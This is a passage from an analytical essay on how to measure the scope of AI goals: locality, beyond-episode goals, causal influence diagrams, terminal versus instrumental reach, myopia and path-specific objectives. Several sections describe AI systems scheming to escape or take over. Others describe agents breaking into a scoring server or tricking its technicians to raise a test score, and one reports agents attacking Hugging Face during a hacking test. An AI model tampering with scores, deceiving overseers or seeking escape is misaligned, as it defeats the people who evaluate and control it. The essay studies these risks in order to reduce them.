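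Collman points out that caring about an entire galaxy gets the same locality as caring about one vase on the far side of it, because the ball has to reach just as far. Moving the ball's centre doesn't help, since the sum comes out the same. He suggests measuring the displacement and the size of the region separately. For anyone who wants a single number, he proposes covering the relevant places with several balls, each with at least some minimum radius k:

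locality = 1 / (smallest possible sum of the balls' radii)

With the minimum radius k set to 1 metre, the vase needs one ball, for a sum of 1 metre. The galaxy needs a ball with a radius of tens of thousands of light years. Three doorsteps in different streets need three balls, for a sum of 3 metres. G1 therefore gets 1, and G2 and G3 get 3, the same as their variable counts. Without the minimum radius, very small things would add almost nothing to the sum. A goal about a thousand scattered memory cells on computer chips, for example, could have a sum well under a millimetre.

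However, the choice of k can reverse a comparison. When k is 1 metre, a room that just fits into a ball of radius 5 metres gets 5, which is more than the three doorsteps get. When k is 10 metres, the room gets 10 and the doorsteps get 30. The formula also leaves out distance, so a memory cell inside the system gets the same number as a vase across the galaxy, although locality was meant to distinguish goals about the system from goals about the world around it. Reporting displacement and size separately, as Collman first suggests, avoids that problem.

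Another reader, John Wentworth, observed that a goal about distant things concerns nearby things only through a summary of them. For example, a goal about doorsteps concerns the van's engine only as far as the engine affects the delivery. Shimi replied that his intuitions came from distributed computing, where each computer in a network works out its own part of a solution. Researchers in that field measure how many links away a computer has to look. More recently, they have also measured how much of the network it has to look at, which they call volume and which may be another option for measuring goals.

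*Seeing Far vs. Seeing Wide* (Rosenbaum, 2019) compares the two measures, distance and volume. If every computer has three links, up to about 3.1 million computers can lie within 20 links, but the path to a single computer at that distance contains only 21. Volume would therefore distinguish the galaxy from the vase. A distant vase would still count for more than a nearby one, because the region has to be connected. But Rosenbaum shows that, for some problems, methods that use random choices need to look at far less of the network than methods that don't, so a volume measure for goals would have to specify how the checking is done.

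Collman also objects that the worst-case distance is often unlimited, even for a seemingly local goal like keeping a room above 23 degrees. Someone could move the room across the continent, or split it into four pieces and put each in a separate galaxy. Someone could also split up the system and put a part of it beside everything its goal concerns, which would make even a worldwide goal local. Collman expects locality to have only two values in the end, one for nearly all goals about the environment and another for goals about inputs, outputs and internals. Locality would then still distinguish a goal about the sensor from one about the room, but not a goal about the room from one about the world's cancer patients.

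A natural reply is to measure the distance in likely circumstances. The average is a poor choice because rare cases can dominate it. If a room extends 5 metres from the thermostat with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and is otherwise 10,000 km away, the average radius is about 10 km. Ignoring the most distant 1 per cent of cases gives 5 metres, which is closer to what people mean by a local goal. But the result then depends on a forecast, and a capable agent may be able to change what is likely.

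The required distance also depends on how certain one needs to be. Someone who seems to have just eaten an ice cream might have been fooled by a magician or a virtual-reality machine, and no amount of searching would rule this out completely. Collman therefore proposes choosing a probability p and asking how far one must look to know with more than that probability that the system has achieved its goal. The dispatch agent might need only its log for 95 per cent confidence but a photograph of the doorstep for 99 per cent. Collman adds that this creates the opposite problem of making nearly all goals local, because a system can check most of them by consulting its own memory.

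Both problems arise from confusing where the system finds evidence with what its goal is about. Whether parcel 1 is on the doorstep doesn't depend on how confident the agent is. If the ball must enclose the facts that determine whether the goal is met, and we assume the evaluator knows everything inside the ball, then neither doubt nor memory affects the radius. Collman is right that the level of certainty a system seeks matters for safety, but it is better to treat that level as part of how hard the system pursues its goal.

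Collman goes on to doubt whether any goals are really about the environment, since a system can only ever check its input, output and internal state. There is a mathematical argument for this view. Let u(X) be the utility of the world's full state X, including the parts that the agent can't observe. For every record of observations o and actions a, define:

u′(o, a) = the average of u(X), given o and a

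An agent that maximizes the average of u′ makes the same choices as an agent with the same beliefs that maximizes the average of u. For example, if a delivered parcel is worth 1 and a particular record means delivery is 95 per cent likely, u′ assigns that record 0.95. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent's goal is about the doorstep or about its own records. But the goals differ, because the numbers in u′ come from the agent's beliefs about doorsteps. If someone corrects those beliefs, an agent with u re-evaluates its plans, while an agent with a fixed u′ keeps the old numbers.

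A related disagreement is over whether people refuse to wirehead. Shimi classes most human goals as environmental because humans tend to refuse. Collman thinks they only refuse to choose wireheading openly, and that self-deception is essentially wireheading. If so, a system might wirehead by accident unless it actively looks for signs that its inputs are misleading.

The hardest objection to avoid seems to be that the distance depends on whose world model we use. In Collman's example, we can tell that a system has achieved its goal by looking at memory within 30 centimetres of it, but the system itself has to check another memory location 200 miles away. He argues that the 200 miles should count, because we can't learn anything about the system's behaviour from how far we would have to look. We therefore have to find the relevant places in the system's world model and then measure how far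 away they are in ours. Sometimes the two models hardly correspond. An agent that has only ever played a computer game may want to capture a castle that is 3 km away in the game. In our model, the castle is a pattern of charges on a chip, perhaps a few centimetres from the agent's own code.

### Ngo's scale and Levin's light cone

Richard Ngo described a similar idea in 2020, before he and his colleagues defined broadly scoped goals. He listed *scale* as one of six traits of goal-directed agents, along with self-awareness, planning, concern for consequences, coherence and flexibility. An agent has more scale if its choices respond to effects over larger distances and longer periods. Like locality, scale covers both space and time, but it also includes effects that matter to the agent only as means to something else. For example, an agent that wants one coffee may respond to a strike at a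 distant port because the strike could leave the café without beans. This response shows some scale, even though the agent values only the coffee for its own sake.

In biology, Michael Levin's *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) proposed a measure called a cognitive light cone. Its boundary is the most distant set of events, in space and time, that a system can measure and tries to regulate. Levin plots time and space on separate axes, which shows differences between the two that a single radius would hide. A tick has little memory and responds only to its immediate surroundings. A dog remembers much of its past, but Levin thinks it can't be made to care about what will happen in two weeks or several miles away. Humans can plan decades ahead and sometimes try to affect the whole planet.

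Levin also applies the idea to cancer. Healthy cells exchange electrical signals and work together to maintain a body for decades. On his account, a cell that loses contact with its neighbours returns to pursuing its own growth, even though this may kill both the body and the cell within a year. He cites experiments in which researchers made normal pigment cells in tadpoles spread like cancer by changing the voltage of a particular group of cells, without any genetic damage. The experiments support his view that electrical signals matter in cancer, but they don't measure how far a cell's goals extend.

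Levin's boundary depends on what a system can measure as well as what it tries to regulate, so it combines capability with concern. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Robert Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) later gave more weight to capability by defining the light cone as the scale of the goal state that a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles. Under this definition, a person who wants world peace but has no influence would have a small light cone, and it would grow if they gained influence, even if they still wanted the same thing. This is a drawback for AI safety, where one of the most important cases may be a system whose goals already extend much further than its power to achieve them.

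## Asking whether a goal's concerns extend beyond the task environment

Locality measures how far a goal's concerns extend from the system. Another way to assess causal reach is to ask whether a goal depends on anything outside the task environment. This avoids having to choose between metres and causal steps as the unit of distance, because each variable is either inside or outside the environment. The dispatch agent's task environment is the firm's delivery round, so the three doorsteps are inside it and a rival firm's vans are outside.

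### Beyond-episode goals

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, draws a similar boundary at the end of a training episode. He asks whether an AI system might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A system has little reason to plan like this unless it has a *beyond-episode goal*, a goal about what happens after the episode ends.

Carlsmith defines an episode by how training works, so an episode may not end when the task restarts. Training adjusts a neural network using gradients, which indicate how small changes to the network would affect its score. The episode is the period over which an action's consequences affect these gradients. Suppose developers restart the dispatch agent's simulation every morning, but leave Monday's undelivered parcels in the depot on Tuesday and adjust the agent according to its total for the week. They might call each day an episode, but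 in Carlsmith's sense the episode is the whole week, because training rewards the agent for doing things on Monday that make Tuesday easier.

A goal can be limited to the episode without mentioning episodes or dates. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model cares whether its answer to a user is honest but doesn't care about the answer's effects. The model's concern therefore ends with the answer, before the episode is over.

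Other goals can easily extend beyond the task environment. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, it could learn the goal "get gold coins in this episode" or the goal "get gold coins over all time". Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the model doesn't know that there are other episodes. Carlsmith also suggests that goals may have no time limit by default. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care, after the five minutes are up, whether anyone solves it.

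On the other hand, training works against a beyond-episode goal whenever pursuing the goal lowers the model's reward. If the maths model spends its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it gets a low score. Developers can deliberately set up such conflicts, for example by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and then training it not to accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it does, it might refuse the offer so that training doesn't change its goal.

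A goal's time limit may not be set in calendar time. A model might measure time in simulated steps, clicks or tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If it learns to finish tasks within 100 clicks, those clicks could take ten minutes in training but several weeks with a user who is slow to reply. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely.

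Knowing that a goal extends beyond the task environment doesn't reveal how far it extends. Carlsmith imagines a ten-minute episode and a model that cares about gold coins over the next six months. If the model's first chance to escape human control is a year away, its goal extends beyond the episode but gives it no reason to plan for that escape. Another model might want there to be at least one paperclip, now or later. If it can make a dozen today, it would gain very little from a small chance of joining a future takeover (apart from the ability to keep re-checking its paperclips). In both cases, predicting whether the model will seek power requires knowing more than whether its goal extends beyond the task environment.

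### The equivalent boundary in space or subject matter

The more literal of two ways to extend Carlsmith's idea from time to places and topics would put a variable inside the boundary if changes to it could have affected the training score. The streets and parcels in the dispatch agent's simulation would be inside, while the city's air quality would be outside if the simulation doesn't include it.

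This translation has the awkward consequence that nothing an agent does to raise its training score can count as reaching outside its task. If the score is in a file that the agent can edit, the file is inside the boundary because editing it changes the score, even though the developers never wanted the agent to touch it. If the agent could get a better score by bribing an engineer, the engineer would be inside the boundary as well.

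Alternatively, we can draw the boundary around the task environment the developers intend, which clearly excludes the engineer. However, intentions can be vague, whereas an episode ends at a particular time. The delivery round includes the customer's doorstep, but it's less clear whether it includes the customer's opinion of the firm. The intended boundary still seems more useful for space and subject matter, provided the developers write down what is inside it before they look at what the agent does. Otherwise they could excuse almost any behaviour by moving the boundary afterwards.

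### Causal influence diagrams

An agent may care about something outside the boundary for its own sake, or only because it affects something inside. Causal influence diagrams make it possible to separate the two. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to work out which parts of the world an agent has reason to influence. A diagram has three kinds of node:

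- A *decision node* is a choice that the agent makes.
- A *chance node* is anything else in the world that the diagram includes. (Everitt and colleagues call these structure nodes.)
- A *utility node* is a quantity that the agent tries to make as large as possible. If there are several, the agent maximizes their sum.

As in Shimi's causal graphs, arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it decides, and no arrow starts at a utility node.

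Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. Its decision is which posts to show, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them, but they also have an indirect effect:

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

The system may therefore have reason to change the user's opinions. For instance, it might be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the system could get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. Everitt and colleagues call this an *instrumental control incentive*. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on a variable X if and only if there is a path of arrows that leads from the decision to X and from X to a utility node:

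decision → … → X → … → utility

The exact definition compares two amounts of expected utility. The first is what the agent gets from an optimal policy, meaning a best possible rule for choosing. The second is what it would get if X took the value that some particular decision would give it, but that decision had no other effect. If the two amounts differ for every optimal policy, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

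The path shows only that an incentive is possible. Whether there is one, and how strong it is, depends on the quantitative relationships the arrows represent. If people's opinions had no effect on what they click, the recommender would have no incentive to change those opinions, even if the diagram included an arrow from opinions to clicks. The method also requires knowing which variables affect which. For agents that make many decisions, one can analyse one decision at a time by assuming a policy for the later ones.

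A related concept, *value of control*, drops the requirement that the agent can affect X. The user's opinions before seeing any posts also influence clicks, so the recommender would benefit from choosing them, but it can't change the past. These opinions have value of control but no instrumental control incentive. The test for value of control is whether a path leads from X to the utility, after deleting arrows that only bring the agent information it has no use for.

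### Terminal and instrumental reach

With a diagram and a boundary, we can sort the variables outside the task environment into two sets, which may overlap:

- *Terminal reach* is the set of outside variables with an arrow directly into a utility node.
- *Instrumental reach* is the set of outside variables on which the agent may have an instrumental control incentive, because they are on a path from its decision to its utility.

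The word "instrumental" in the name of the incentive is slightly misleading here. The recommender also has an instrumental control incentive on clicks, which are the very thing it is trying to get. A path from the decision to the utility therefore isn't enough to show that the agent cares about a variable only as a means. For that, we also have to check whether the variable has its own arrow into the utility node. (Which arrows are direct depends on which variables someone chose to draw.)

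Suppose an agent takes a programming test and cares about nothing except its score. The task environment contains the questions, the agent's answers and the score. The program that calculates the score runs on another company's server, which is outside the task environment, but the agent has found a way to connect to it. The diagram has two paths:

actions → answers → score → utility

actions → outside server → score → utility

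The only arrow into the utility node comes from the score, which is inside the boundary, so the agent's terminal reach is empty. The server is on a path from the agent's actions to its utility, so it is in the agent's instrumental reach. If the agent can also email the technicians who run the server, and could trick one of them into changing the score, the technicians are in its instrumental reach too.

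In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. An agent with empty terminal reach could have had that motive, but so could an agent that wanted a high score for some further purpose.

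Carlsmith makes a similar point about time-limited goals. A model whose only goal is reward within the current episode could still fake good intentions, or even try to escape or take over, if this would get it the reward. He thinks this is especially likely if the episode is long.

An agent can also have terminal reach without instrumental reach. The table compares the test agent with an agent that wants a distant war to end.

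| Agent and situation | Terminal reach | Instrumental reach |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a high score, can connect to the server | Empty | The server |
| Wants a high score, can't affect anything outside | Empty | Empty |
| Wants the war to end, can't affect anything outside | The war | Empty |
| Wants the war to end, can write to diplomats | The war | The diplomats and the war |

For a boundary in time, it is mostly unnecessary to distinguish what a goal directly concerns from what the agent has instrumental reasons to control. Causes come before their effects, so nothing that happens after an episode can affect a score within it. If a goal directly concerns nothing after the episode, the agent also has no instrumental reason to control anything after it. But a server on another continent can affect a score here, so a version of Carlsmith's boundary based on places or topics has to specify which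 of the two it limits.

### Attempts to ignore some causal paths

An agent with a narrow goal would be safer if it ignored some of the ways it could achieve that goal. In *Partial Agency* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski discusses systems that optimize through one causal channel while ignoring another. A forecaster, for example, can make its beliefs match the world by changing its beliefs or by changing the world. We usually want it to change only its beliefs.

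Demski argues that ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns to answer each of a series of questions correctly, tends to produce this restraint without anyone designing it. Suppose a network could make question 2 much easier by answering question 1 slightly worse. The lower score on question 1 counts against the parts of the network that did the manipulating. The higher score on question 2 reinforces whichever parts gave the easy answer, and these may have had nothing to do with the manipulation. Because the manipulating parts get little of that benefit, training tends to weaken them. Reinforcement learning is different because it tracks which behaviour helped over time, so it can reward an agent for making later tasks easier.

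Demski acknowledges that this protection is fragile. If the same parts of the network both manipulate question 1 and exploit question 2, training may strengthen them after all. He also points out that a training process that neither rewards nor penalizes the use of some channel may still produce an agent that cares about that channel. An agent could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having much longer-term goals.

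In the comments on the post, Wei Dai raised a different problem. A network might learn the goal of reducing the number in the computer's memory that records its error on the current question. It would give good answers as long as this was the easiest way to reduce the number. If it became capable enough, it might instead output something that exploited a flaw in the computer, allowing it to take control and overwrite the number. This network is short-sighted in the way Demski described, because it never sacrifices one question for another, but it still changes the world to fit its answer. Another reader thought training was unlikely to produce such a goal, since the network would need a complicated model of its own computer. Wei Dai replied that simpler goals would score worse on sufficiently varied questions, so enough training might produce the more complicated one. Demski accepted that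 short-sightedness is probably a weaker condition than optimizing in only one direction.

Demski later gave a more precise definition of short-sightedness, or *myopia*. Let fₙ(i) be the weight that an agent's nth decision gives to its ith reward. In the extreme case, which he calls absolute myopia, each decision gives weight 1 to its own reward and 0 to all others. If the dispatch agent were absolutely myopic, with one decision and one reward per day, it would refuse to give up one point on Monday for five extra points on Tuesday. More generally, an agent is myopic if no single list of reward weights fits all its decisions.

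Absolute myopia stops an agent from lying today to make tomorrow's questions easier, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a system forecasts publicly whether a bank will fail. If it predicts failure, customers will panic and withdraw their money, so the forecast has a 99 per cent chance of being right. If it predicts survival, the chance is 90 per cent. A system whose only goal is to get this one forecast right does better by predicting failure. The bank is outside its task, but the forecast's effect on the bank changes the reward for that same forecast. Demski also considered defining myopia as refusing certain improvements that would leave the agent no worse off overall. That definition can cover the bank, but it describes only what the agent passes up, not what it is trying to do.

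*MONA* (2025) describes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that limits how far ahead the agent's incentives extend, and proves the limit using Everitt and colleagues' criterion. At each step, the agent's objective includes only the immediate reward and an approval score for that step. The score can reflect longer-term consequences, so the agent doesn't have to consider them. At step 3 of a ten-step task, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on the states and rewards of steps 3 to 10, while a MONA agent has one only on the state, reward and approval of step 3.

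This is a strong result about time, but it doesn't confine the agent's incentives to its immediate surroundings. The state at step 3 could include a server on the other side of the world, and the theorem doesn't rule out an incentive to tamper with it if this pays off immediately. The agent also has reason to influence the approval score, so it might try to deceive whoever gives the approval. The theorem is about the objective that developers train with, but a trained agent might pursue something else, like the agent that kept collecting keys with no boxes left to open.

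A more direct method is to specify which causal paths don't count. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into a robust part, which the agent may use as a means to its goal, and a delicate part, which it may not. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence, and a person's political beliefs are a possible example. If Z is the delicate part, a is an action and ā is some default action, the agent evaluates a by:

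U(a, Z as it would be after ā)

An ordinary agent would use the value Z would have after action a. Fixing Z at its default value instead gives the agent no credit for any improvement that comes from changing Z, which removes its instrumental control incentive on Z.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a very simple environment, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is always open and gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. For an agent that evaluates its actions as if the person were still on the path, pushing achieves nothing, so it takes the long path. If pushing also carried a penalty of 11 that neither agent knew about, the ordinary agent would score −1 and the other agent would score 1.

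The agent with the path-specific objective still responds to where the person is. When it was made to act at random 10 per cent of the time, it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident and then took the short path. It benefits from the person being in the river, but has no incentive to put them there. In the terms used above, the person's position still has value of control. In Farquhar and colleagues' general diagram, the delicate state still has an arrow into the reward, so the method can reduce an agent's instrumental reach without changing its terminal reach.

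A path-specific objective is quite different from Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact penalty, which gives an AI the goal of keeping billions of variables as they would have been without the AI. An agent with a path-specific objective tries neither to change the delicate state nor to preserve it, so the method is safe only if that state is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it when nobody is trying to influence it.

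In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more loyal to the service when they clicked on an article, and more interested in the topics they were shown. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as something the system could legitimately try to increase. They tried three ways of setting the default preferences. Compared with ordinary training, each slowed the change in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. But the preferences still changed considerably. Even random recommendations shifted them somewhat, because users in this simulation always became more interested in what they saw. An accurate system shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it will change their preferences whether or not it has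 an incentive to.

The method also requires a causal diagram of the agent's surroundings, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. For effects that last more than one time step, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific objective, though researchers can calculate it in a simulation or approximate it using further assumptions. They must be able to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard for something like a belief. Deciding what is delicate is partly an ethical question. For the agent taking the programming test, the developers would have to include the outside server in the delicate state. If they cut the path through the server but forgot about the technicians, the agent would still have reason to email the technicians.

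### Which kind of reach should define goal scope

The best argument for using instrumental reach is that it covers more of the ways an agent can cause harm. An agent that breaks into a server to improve its test score does the same damage as one that cares about the server itself. A developer deciding which machines to protect needs to know everything the agent has reason to influence, so an empty terminal reach would be falsely reassuring. We may also have better evidence about an agent's instrumental reach. If an agent works hard to control something, we can be fairly confident that controlling it is useful to the agent, even if we don't know why.

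But instrumental reach can change while the goal stays the same. It shrinks to nothing if the developers block the test agent's connection to the server, and grows again if the agent learns a new way to break in. Instrumental reach therefore combines the goal with the agent's abilities and the security of its surroundings, much as Levin's light cone combines concern with capability.

A test that counted instrumental reach would also fail to distinguish between the goals of very capable agents. An agent that can influence almost anything will find some use for electricity, money and computers, whether its goal is to get one cup of coffee or to end all infectious disease. Both agents' instrumental reach could cover most of the economy, even though the second goal is far broader.

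A definition of goal scope should therefore use terminal reach, including variables that the agent can't influence yet, such as the distant war. Developers should also assess instrumental reach separately and state the abilities and environment they are assuming. The distinction affects which precautions will last. If developers completely cut off the server and every other outside route to the score, an agent that wants only a high score has no further reason to interfere with anything outside the test, but an agent that wants the war to end still has a reason to look for a way out.

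## Why the numbers depend on how the world is described

Terminal reach is a set of variables, and the variable count is the size of such a set, so both depend on which variables someone picks to describe the world. Three variables that record deliveries describe the dispatch agent's eight states, but other sets of three describe the same states just as completely. *Recoding* replaces one such set with another, without adding or removing knowledge or changing how the goal ranks the states. A measure of breadth that changes under recoding depends on both the goal and the description, so the goal has no breadth of that kind on its own.

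### Recoding the parcel example

Keep the variable "parcel 1 is delivered" and replace the other two with these:

- Parcels 1 and 2 have the same status.
- Parcels 1 and 3 have the same status.

The new answers determine the old ones. For example, if parcel 1 hasn't arrived and parcels 1 and 2 differ in status, parcel 2 must have arrived. There are still eight states, but the four in which parcel 1 hasn't arrived have new labels. The label for the state in which nothing has arrived changes from 000 to 011.

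"Parcel 2 is delivered" used to be a single variable. Now it depends on two, because it is true when the first two new variables are both yes or both no. The goal that parcels 1 and 2 have the same status, which might make sense if they contain a left shoe and a right shoe, now depends on one variable instead of two.

| Goal | Classes | States that satisfy it, of 8 | Variables, old description | Variables, new description |
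|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1: parcel 1 arrives | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel 2 arrives | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Parcels 1 and 2 have the same status | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| G2: all parcels arrive | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Changing the description swaps the order of the second and third goals. This is worse than a change of units, because switching from metres to feet changes every measurement but not which of two tables is longer.

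Recoding can give any yes-or-no goal with the same share as G1 a variable count of 1. There are 70 such goals, one for each way to choose four of the eight states. In any one description with three yes-or-no variables, only six of them depend on a single variable. But each of the 70 does so in some description, because we can make the goal itself the first variable and use the other two to tell apart the four states where the goal is met, and likewise the four where it isn't. For example, "an odd number of parcels arrives" depends on every parcel in the old description but on only one variable in a description built this way.

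With three yes-or-no variables, the share of states that satisfy a goal limits how low its variable count can be. If a goal doesn't depend on one of the variables, changing that variable never affects whether the goal is satisfied, so the satisfying states come in pairs and their number is even. Exactly one state satisfies G2, so its variable count is 3 in every such description. This limit disappears if variables can have more than two values. A single variable, "how the round ended", with eight possible values can describe all eight states, and any goal that some states satisfy and others don't then has a variable count of 1.

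Recoding doesn't change the class count or the share, because both depend only on the states. But the class count measures how finely a goal grades its results, and the share measures how demanding the goal is. The variable count comes closest to measuring breadth, but recoding can change it.

Even the share is reliable only when there are finitely many states. Suppose a van has 60 km to drive at a steady speed between 30 and 60 km/h, so the trip takes between one and two hours. An agent wants the trip to take at most 90 minutes, which requires a speed of at least 40 km/h. This goal covers half the range of possible times but two-thirds of the range of possible speeds.

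The region count also changes with the description. Parcels 1 and 2 are going to the harbour district and parcel 3 to the old town, so the variable "parcels 1 and 3 have the same status" belongs to both districts. In the new description, a goal about parcel 3 alone depends on that variable and on the status of parcel 1, so it covers both districts instead of only the old town.

The number of causal steps also depends on the description. In the chain from dispatch order to van to doorstep, if a van that sets out always delivers, we can replace the doorstep variable with "the doorstep matches the van", which is true if the van has gone out and the parcel is there, or if neither has happened. The order has no effect on this new variable. Parcel 1's arrival used to be two steps from the order. It now depends on the van, which is one step from the order, and on the new variable, which no path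 of arrows connects to the order.

Terminal reach also depends on how the world is described. An agent that cares only about its test score has an empty terminal reach, because the score is inside the task environment. But we could instead describe the score using two other variables: whether the outside server recorded a pass, and whether the agent's score agrees with that record. The goal then depends directly on the server's record, which is outside the task environment.

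Distance in metres depends less on how we describe the world. Whether parcel 2 has arrived depends on facts at one doorstep, whatever we call them. But this works only because we keep a map of physical space alongside the variables and treat that map as the right way to divide up the world.

### Miller, Spirtes, Woodward and Savage

The parcel recoding has the same structure as an example that the philosopher David Miller used in 1974 to criticize attempts to measure how close a false theory is to the truth by counting what it gets right. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The forecast "cold, rainy and windy" contains one error, and "cold, dry and still" contains three. Now call the weather *Minnesotan* if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and *Arizonan* if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast gets all three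 wrong, while the second is wrong only about the heat.

Miller's example proves that the number of errors depends on the vocabulary, but not that "Minnesotan" is as good a word as "rainy". Anyone who wants to count errors or variables can still try to defend one vocabulary over the others.

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, extends the problem to cause and effect. His simplest example has two particles that don't influence each other, with positions P₁ and P₂. He describes them instead by:

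C = 2P₁ + P₂

D = P₁ + 2P₂

If P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 3, then C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle to position 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6, so an action on one variable in the old description is an action on both in the new one. Likewise, changing C while keeping D fixed requires moving both particles. The same is true of the parcels. Delivering parcel 1 when nothing else has arrived changes the new label from 011 to 100, which alters all three variables. Changing only the first new variable, so that the label goes from 011 to 111, requires delivering all three parcels.

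In another of Spirtes's examples, A causes B but B has no effect on A. After he mixes the two variables in the same way and lets the system settle, each new variable depends on the other. The causal graph now contains a loop, which the graphs Shimi suggests for measuring locality can't have. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear models in general, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. He finds that the difficulty of telling the two descriptions apart is quite general, although Spirtes's first example might look contrived.

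Whether the dispatch order affects the doorstep may be a fact about the world, whatever variables we use, but the number of steps between them depends on the variables. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory holds, roughly, that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), Woodward at first defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables, but later removed this restriction from his most general concept, *contributing cause*. X is a contributing cause of Y if it meets the definition in at least one set of variables, so the dispatch order may count as a cause whichever set we choose. But each step is a *direct* cause, and whether a cause is direct still depends on which variables are in the set.

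Decision theory doesn't supply the right variables either. According to the notes in *Scope*, theorems that derive a utility function from consistent choices start with a fixed set of actions and states. Leonard Savage, who proved one of the best-known of these theorems in 1954, called such a simplified set of states a *small world*. His theorem characterizes consistent preferences once someone has chosen a small world. Savage thought choosing one was a matter of judgement and doubted anyone could state complete principles for it. Small worlds also leave out distinctions, which raises a further problem when an agent later learns to make them.

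### Whether some variables are better than others

No delivery firm would use the recoded variables, and the reason seems to be more than habit. A driver can deliver parcel 1 without affecting the other two, but changing only the first recoded variable would require reversing the status of all three parcels at once, delivering those still in the depot and taking back those that have already arrived.

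Spirtes considers a similar argument for the particles. Because they are in different places, changing C while keeping D fixed requires moving both at the same moment in a coordinated way. No reliable mechanism could do this by responding at one place to conditions at the other, since the signal would have to travel faster than light.

But he doesn't think this settles the matter for most sciences. People who pass a law or prescribe a drug often don't know which variable they are changing. Many important properties, such as a country's economic output and its inflation rate, also don't have separate locations. The same is true of many things an AI system's goal might concern, such as a customer's trust in a firm and her satisfaction with it.

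Another test is whether an intervention on the variable is well defined. Total cholesterol fails this test because it is the sum of LDL, which causes heart attacks, and HDL, which prevents them. Raising total cholesterol by ten points has no definite effect on the heart until someone specifies which of the two to raise. Dong proposes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it.

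This test helps with the goal "make paperclips", which has a variable count of 1 if the world model records only the total. Adding a billion paperclips to the total could mean using up iron on Earth or on Mars. These have very different effects on people, so someone studying those effects should record paperclips planet by planet. Someone who cares only about the total doesn't need the locations, and the single number passes the test. The right variable count therefore depends on which effects someone wants to study.

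Poorly chosen variables can also cause practical errors. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) cites Woodward, among others, for the point that some choices of variables lead to less informative, or even false, causal claims. The paper shows that ill-defined variables can mislead standard methods for finding causes in data, and it suggests detecting them by separating the data into statistically independent components.

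Testing for independence can sometimes distinguish the delivery variables from the recoded ones. Suppose each parcel has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, independently of the others. Parcels 1 and 2 then have the same status 82 per cent of the time, and so do parcels 1 and 3. If these two facts were independent, both would hold about 67 per cent of the time, but both hold 73 per cent of the time. The recoded variables are therefore correlated, even though neither causes the other. But if each parcel's chance is 50 per cent, all eight states are equally likely and the recoded variables are independent too. For linear systems with normally distributed variables, Spirtes finds that infinitely many recodings pass the independence test.

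Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's theory, as he formulated it, doesn't effectively constrain the choice of variables, and so either fails to favor abstract explanations over detailed ones or favors them too much. If she is right, we can't use the theory to decide whether to describe a delivery in terms of parcels or molecules, and those descriptions would give enormously different counts.

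These tests still seem good enough to rule out many strange descriptions. They justify describing an ordinary depot in terms of parcels rather than matches between parcels, but they don't identify one correct list of variables for every goal.

### Frame-dependence and possible goals in AI research

AI researchers have run into a more basic version of the problem, which concerns whether a system has goals at all. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can only attribute agency to a system relative to a *reference frame*, meaning a set of choices about how to describe it. They start from a definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions, and argue that each condition requires a choice:

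1. An agent must have a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a learning program, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network or just its last few layers.
2. An agent must be the source of its actions. A test for this in a causal model depends on which variables the model includes, and there are cases in which one plausible set reveals an agent and another doesn't.
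3. An agent must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a rock on a slope fits the goal of rolling down. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as whether the goal helps us to explain the behaviour.
4. An agent must adapt. A program that always responds to the same input with the same action is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if we regard it as one fixed rule.

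Since agency requires all four conditions, they conclude that it depends on the frame too. They don't offer a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest one could use predictive or explanatory power.

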